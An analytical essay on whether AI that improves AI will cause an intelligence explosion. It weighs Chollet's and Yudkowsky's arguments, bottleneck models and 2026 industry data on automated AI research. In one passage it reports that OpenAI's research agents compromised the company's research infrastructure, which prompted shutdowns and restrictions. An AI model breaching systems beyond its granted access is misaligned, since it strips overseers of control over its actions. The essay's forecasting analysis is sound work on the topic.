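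But output does not measure problem-solving ability, because part of it reflects the number of people. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at about 4.7 per cent a year. Around 1970 the world's population was growing at nearly 2 per cent a year, so about two fifths of that economic growth came from population growth.

Output per person can grow exponentially even if discoveries arrive at a constant rate. Suppose that researchers make ten discoveries every year and that each raises output per person by 0.2 per cent. Output per person would then grow by about 2 per cent a year and double every 35 years. Whether the same history shows linear or exponential growth therefore depends on whether we count discoveries or measure output per person.

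Chollet's straight line is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's curve, though "measurably" is too strong, because there is no agreed way to measure how much physics advanced in half a century. The curve also doesn't show what Yudkowsky needs it to, because exponential growth in output could depend on a growing number of researchers. If science made similar progress in each half of the twentieth century but had far more scientists in the second half, the average scientist contributed less in that half.

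Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed the pattern mostly on human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot". Bureaucracy may be part of the reason, but research productivity fell in seed breeding and chip-making as well as across most companies, so the explanation would have to hold for a wide range of organisations. Chollet pointed instead to the burden of knowledge, which would slow down even a well-run laboratory. Yudkowsky did not deny that burden, but answered that it comes from the limits of human brains, which can't hold a whole field or copy what they know into a newborn child.

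## What the human case implies for machines that improve themselves

If research slows because human brains can't hold a whole field, machines without that limit could speed it up. If it slows mainly because experiments are expensive or the remaining problems are hard, machine researchers would help less. Chollet thought the history of civilisation favoured the less dramatic outcome. On 27 November 2017 he published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the essay that Yudkowsky answered.

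### Chollet's argument from civilisation

The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing as well as a brain, so a better brain alone achieves little.
2. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in shared tools such as books, computers and mathematics.
3. Civilisation has long used those tools to make better tools, so it already improves itself.
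4. Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks and opposition, which keep their progress roughly steady.
5. Better artificial brains would be one more tool within that system.

Therefore AI will add to civilisation's progress without changing its pace.

Chollet supported premise 1 with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, each species' intelligence is specialized for living as that species, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

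Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI uses the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another head as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2 and reaches 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule works because real coins have stable biases, and it can learn any of them. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, past tosses would not help predict the next one and the rule would be useless. A person is more general still, because she would notice a repeating pattern of head, tail, tail, whereas the rule would only settle on a one in three chance of heads.

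Some methods are more general than others in a world that has patterns, which is why people could work on the Moon. This refutes the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, but not the weaker claim that any mind needs experience. Yudkowsky accepts the weaker claim and asks how much experience a machine would need, and whether getting it would take three decades or three days.

Chollet argued that if brainpower determined what people achieve, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky answered that people differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would show that no human could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to treat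 the best human as a limit on machines, but it gives no estimate of what a better machine could do.

Chollet predicted from premise 2 that no individual could build a superhuman AI and that "it is civilization as a whole" that will do so, over centuries. Such an AI, he argued, would be no more able than a person to build something better than itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. In three days it passed everything that generations of human players had learned. Yudkowsky asked why one system could overtake a civilisation at Go but not at designing AI.

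One possible answer is how hard it is to get feedback. A computer can play a game of Go very quickly, and the result is certain. But testing a new way to train a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the result may still be ambiguous.

### Why a precedent doesn't set the speed

Chollet's conclusion depends most on premises 3 to 5. He wrote that the loop had been running for a long time and that the arrival of "better brains" would "not qualitatively affect it". Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". He imagines someone arguing that a supernova is nothing to worry about, because thermonuclear weapons also release heat by fusing light elements and society has learned to manage those. Weapons and supernovae do have something in common, but we can't use that similarity to predict how large an explosion will be.

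Feedback loops range from savings accounts to nuclear bombs, so knowing that civilisation and a self-improving machine are both feedback loops doesn't tell us how fast the machine would improve. Yudkowsky's objection is correct, and it applies equally to inferring a fast loop in AI from a fast loop in uranium. Civilisation is still useful evidence about obstacles to progress, such as the burden of knowledge, because machines may meet some of them too.

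In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a later interview clip, Chollet puts more weight on obstacles than on precedent. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but argues that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In his reply to Chollet's earlier essay, Yudkowsky argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat in 1200. He agreed that growth must eventually meet physical limits, but thought those limits too distant to be reassuring.

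They also disagreed about whether human thinking is a bottleneck now. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, with ordinary computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times faster.

A short calculation shows what that guess assumes. Let f be the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, such as time spent waiting for a computer. If everything else goes 1,000 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

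1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/1,000)

The answer is about 48 if f is 2 per cent, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess, but only 5 if f is 20 per cent. Yudkowsky could keep f small because he expected the faster researchers to switch to experiments that needed less computing. Chollet's claim requires f to be close to 100 per cent, which is hard to believe because the work consists largely of having ideas, writing programs and interpreting results.

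### Machines that already help to build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Vinding uses the history of tools to reach a conclusion like Chollet's. He quotes a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who expected a turning point when a machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Vinding thinks this would be less of a change than it seems, because people have always used their newest tools to make the next ones. Computers already do calculations for engineers that no unaided person could do, so superhuman abilities are already helping to produce new ones.

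His main example comes from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers used computers built with its faster chips, which could run better simulations and do more of the work of designing the next chip. Yet Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Naam observed that the percentage growth of Intel and Google had slowed as they got bigger.

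Moore's law is a better test than company growth, since a firm that keeps getting better at making chips can still run out of customers. Keeping up Moore's law took ever more researchers, even though they had far better computers. Faster chips did help with chip design, but not enough to maintain the pace without more people. This supports Vinding's reading of the past, but it doesn't settle what would happen if machines could do the work of the additional researchers as well as provide the tools.

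Vinding answers that other shortages would soon appear. Even a million times as many agents writing software would have to wait for factories to make hardware and for power stations to run it, so intelligence could explode only if the whole economy could. This is persuasive for the long run. In the short run, though, better software can get more out of existing chips, and how much more is one of the main points in dispute.

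The same history can also support a forecast of faster progress. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, but disagreed with him about the pace of progress. He thought science had been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers that physicists then use for simulations. He expected the acceleration to continue through better tools, without any machine that resembles a person.

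Specialists were still divided along these lines in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

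### What an AI inherits from culture

Premise 2 can also support the opposite conclusion. If people owe most of their power to accumulated culture, a machine that can absorb culture quickly should become powerful quickly. A child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of what people know. Developers train an AI model on a large part of what people have written, and every copy of the model starts with all of it.

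Small copying errors add up as a skill passes from one learner to the next. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the expected length of a chain of learners, since the skill is lost half as often at each step. At 99.9 per cent, the chain would be a hundred times as long as at 90 per cent. Software can be copied perfectly, so a skill that one system acquires can spread to a million others and never disappear. In Henrich's model, this amounts to setting the copying loss, α, to zero, which would let a group of any size keep what it learns. But perfect copying removes the accidental variety that selection works on, so machines would have to create variety through deliberate experiments.

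Genewein and colleagues add that digital agents can exchange information much faster than people can talk. Developers can also redesign the agents, so AI could use the genetic, cultural and cooperative routes at the same time. People have relied almost entirely on culture and cooperation for the last ten thousand years.

Several things reduce this head start. Some knowledge is never written down, such as Faggin's understanding of how to turn an architecture into a working chip. An AI that starts with everything people have discovered is left with the problems they found too hard. Genewein and colleagues expect agents that look for new laws of physics to meet an "embodied bottleneck", because faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions or physical equipment.

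In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how abruptly AI would advance, and some of their readers asked whether it mattered to the debate how humans had actually evolved. One reader, drawing on Henrich, suggested that humans outstripped other animals because they crossed a threshold from almost no cumulative culture to some, which can happen only once. An AI slightly better than people at absorbing culture would therefore join the human economy as a useful worker, rather than outstrip humans as they had outstripped chimpanzees.

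Another reader replied that AI need not follow the human path, whichever story is right. People accumulate knowledge slowly because they sleep, age, die and can't copy themselves. Software has none of these limits, so a single system might do what previously took a civilisation.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is right that human history sets no upper limit on AI. But that history affects how much we can learn from comparing people with chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky does throughout the reply. If better individual reasoning took humans to the Moon, a modest improvement in brains produced an enormous gain in power, and another improvement might do the same. If most of that gain came from culture, we can learn much less from the comparison about the value of a better brain in a world that already has culture.

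### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own systems speed up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown.

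Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty.

Doubling the agents' success rate would not double the speed of research. Suppose that the tasks a researcher gives to agents would otherwise take up half of her time, and that the ones they finish take none of it. At a success rate of 25 per cent she works 1.14 times as fast as she would alone, at 50 per cent 1.33 times, and at 100 per cent only twice as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because she has to check the agents' work, or larger, if agents also help with tasks they can't finish. OpenAI expects the tasks that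 are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, much as Chollet would predict.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

Yet in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark and the October finding can both be true. If AI research is getting harder, help from AI may be keeping progress steady, just as better computers helped chip designers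 keep up Moore's law. The October assessment is better evidence than an interview about whether progress has sped up.

Events at OpenAI that summer also provide a small test of the argument about bottlenecks. Chollet had predicted that self-improvement would provoke "antagonistic processes". On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service used for training until it could add restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Further restrictions on a model called Astra followed in August, and computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and more work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. Chollet was right that opposition would arise, but people largely worked around the shortage it caused, as Yudkowsky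 expected.

### How much depends on computing power

These figures describe the early stages of automation, when several very different futures look alike. Economists often model a research bottleneck with the formula

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, L is the amount of thinking that people and machines do, and C is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily thinking can replace computing power, for instance by designing cleverer and smaller experiments. When ρ is close to zero, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows the pace of research when thinking increases and computing power stays the same.

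| How easily thinking replaces computing | 4.1 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fairly easily (ρ = −0.2) | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Easily (ρ close to 0) | 2.0 | 32 | None |

If an agent's working day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days for each human day would mean 4.1 times as much thinking as people do alone. The three cases would then give nearly the same result, so it would be hard to tell from measurements at this stage which one is correct. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the results would differ sixteenfold.

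Whether progress keeps speeding up also depends on β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips do twice as much thinking and run twice as many experiments. Research then goes twice as fast, but each further gain is 2^β times as hard. Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1. If the extra efficiency helps only with thinking, research speeds up by a factor of only √2, even in the easiest case in the table, so β must be below a half for progress to accelerate.

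Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy. AI software would pass both tests if its β matched the figure for chips, and fail both if it matched the figure for the economy. The β for AI software itself is hard to estimate because companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time.

The human loop could tolerate a larger β, up to 3 on Kremer's assumptions, because more knowledge eventually meant more people. But that population growth took many generations, whereas improved software can run on existing chips as soon as its developers install it. The machine loop may therefore gain less from each round than the human one did and still move much faster, because its rounds are much shorter.

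### Where older expectations have failed

Chiang argued in 2021 that computers would not make themselves smarter. Part of that argument is now out of date, because AI agents write research code, monitor training runs and analyse experiments, and developers use the results to build more capable agents. Chiang also thought that a technological explosion needs large numbers of people. At OpenAI, much of the additional labour now comes from software, although an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a researcher does.

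His positive claim has held up better. Large organisations still do the improving, with people and machines sharing the work and drawing on what others have discovered. No agent at OpenAI or Google DeepMind directs the whole process, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In 2017 Chollet described existing AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. That was accurate then, but one agent can now write programs, search for errors and interpret data. His expectation that superhuman AI would take centuries also looks far too cautious. He was right that civilisation would use AI systems to improve the next ones, which fairly describes current practice. His prediction that no AI could develop a better one on its own has not yet been properly tested.

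### Forecasts that need the label and forecasts that don't

Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement in AI could produce hyperbolic growth or level off if experiments, chip factories or money fail to keep up. Both outcomes would count as recursive improvement, so we can't predict which will happen from the label alone.

| Forecast | What it rests on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
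| Chollet: AI will leave civilisation's pace unchanged | Mainly the label, since it treats both as one kind of system | A lasting speed-up once AI does most of the research |
| Good: machines that design better machines will cause an explosion | Mainly the label, since it follows from what such a machine is | Later gains that get steadily smaller |
| Vinding: hardware and energy will limit the gains | The measurable effect of shortages | Continued acceleration on a fixed stock of chips |
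| Progress will accelerate on existing chips if β is low enough | Measured feedback only | A reliable estimate of β above the threshold |

Yudkowsky's forecast draws on both the kind of improvement and the returns from it. When he argued with Hanson, he gave special importance to changes in the mind that makes the improvements, and someone who doesn't think such changes are special has less reason to expect AI to differ from the human case. But in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Those returns are the same whether or not the process is called recursive. Cunningham and colleagues' test of self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on the label either, since its only criterion is whether progress speeds up when outside inputs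 don't grow.

Some leaders of AI companies have also called for action before there is agreement on the term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from several leading laboratories. They warn that companies could be close to automating AI research and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". They want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work.
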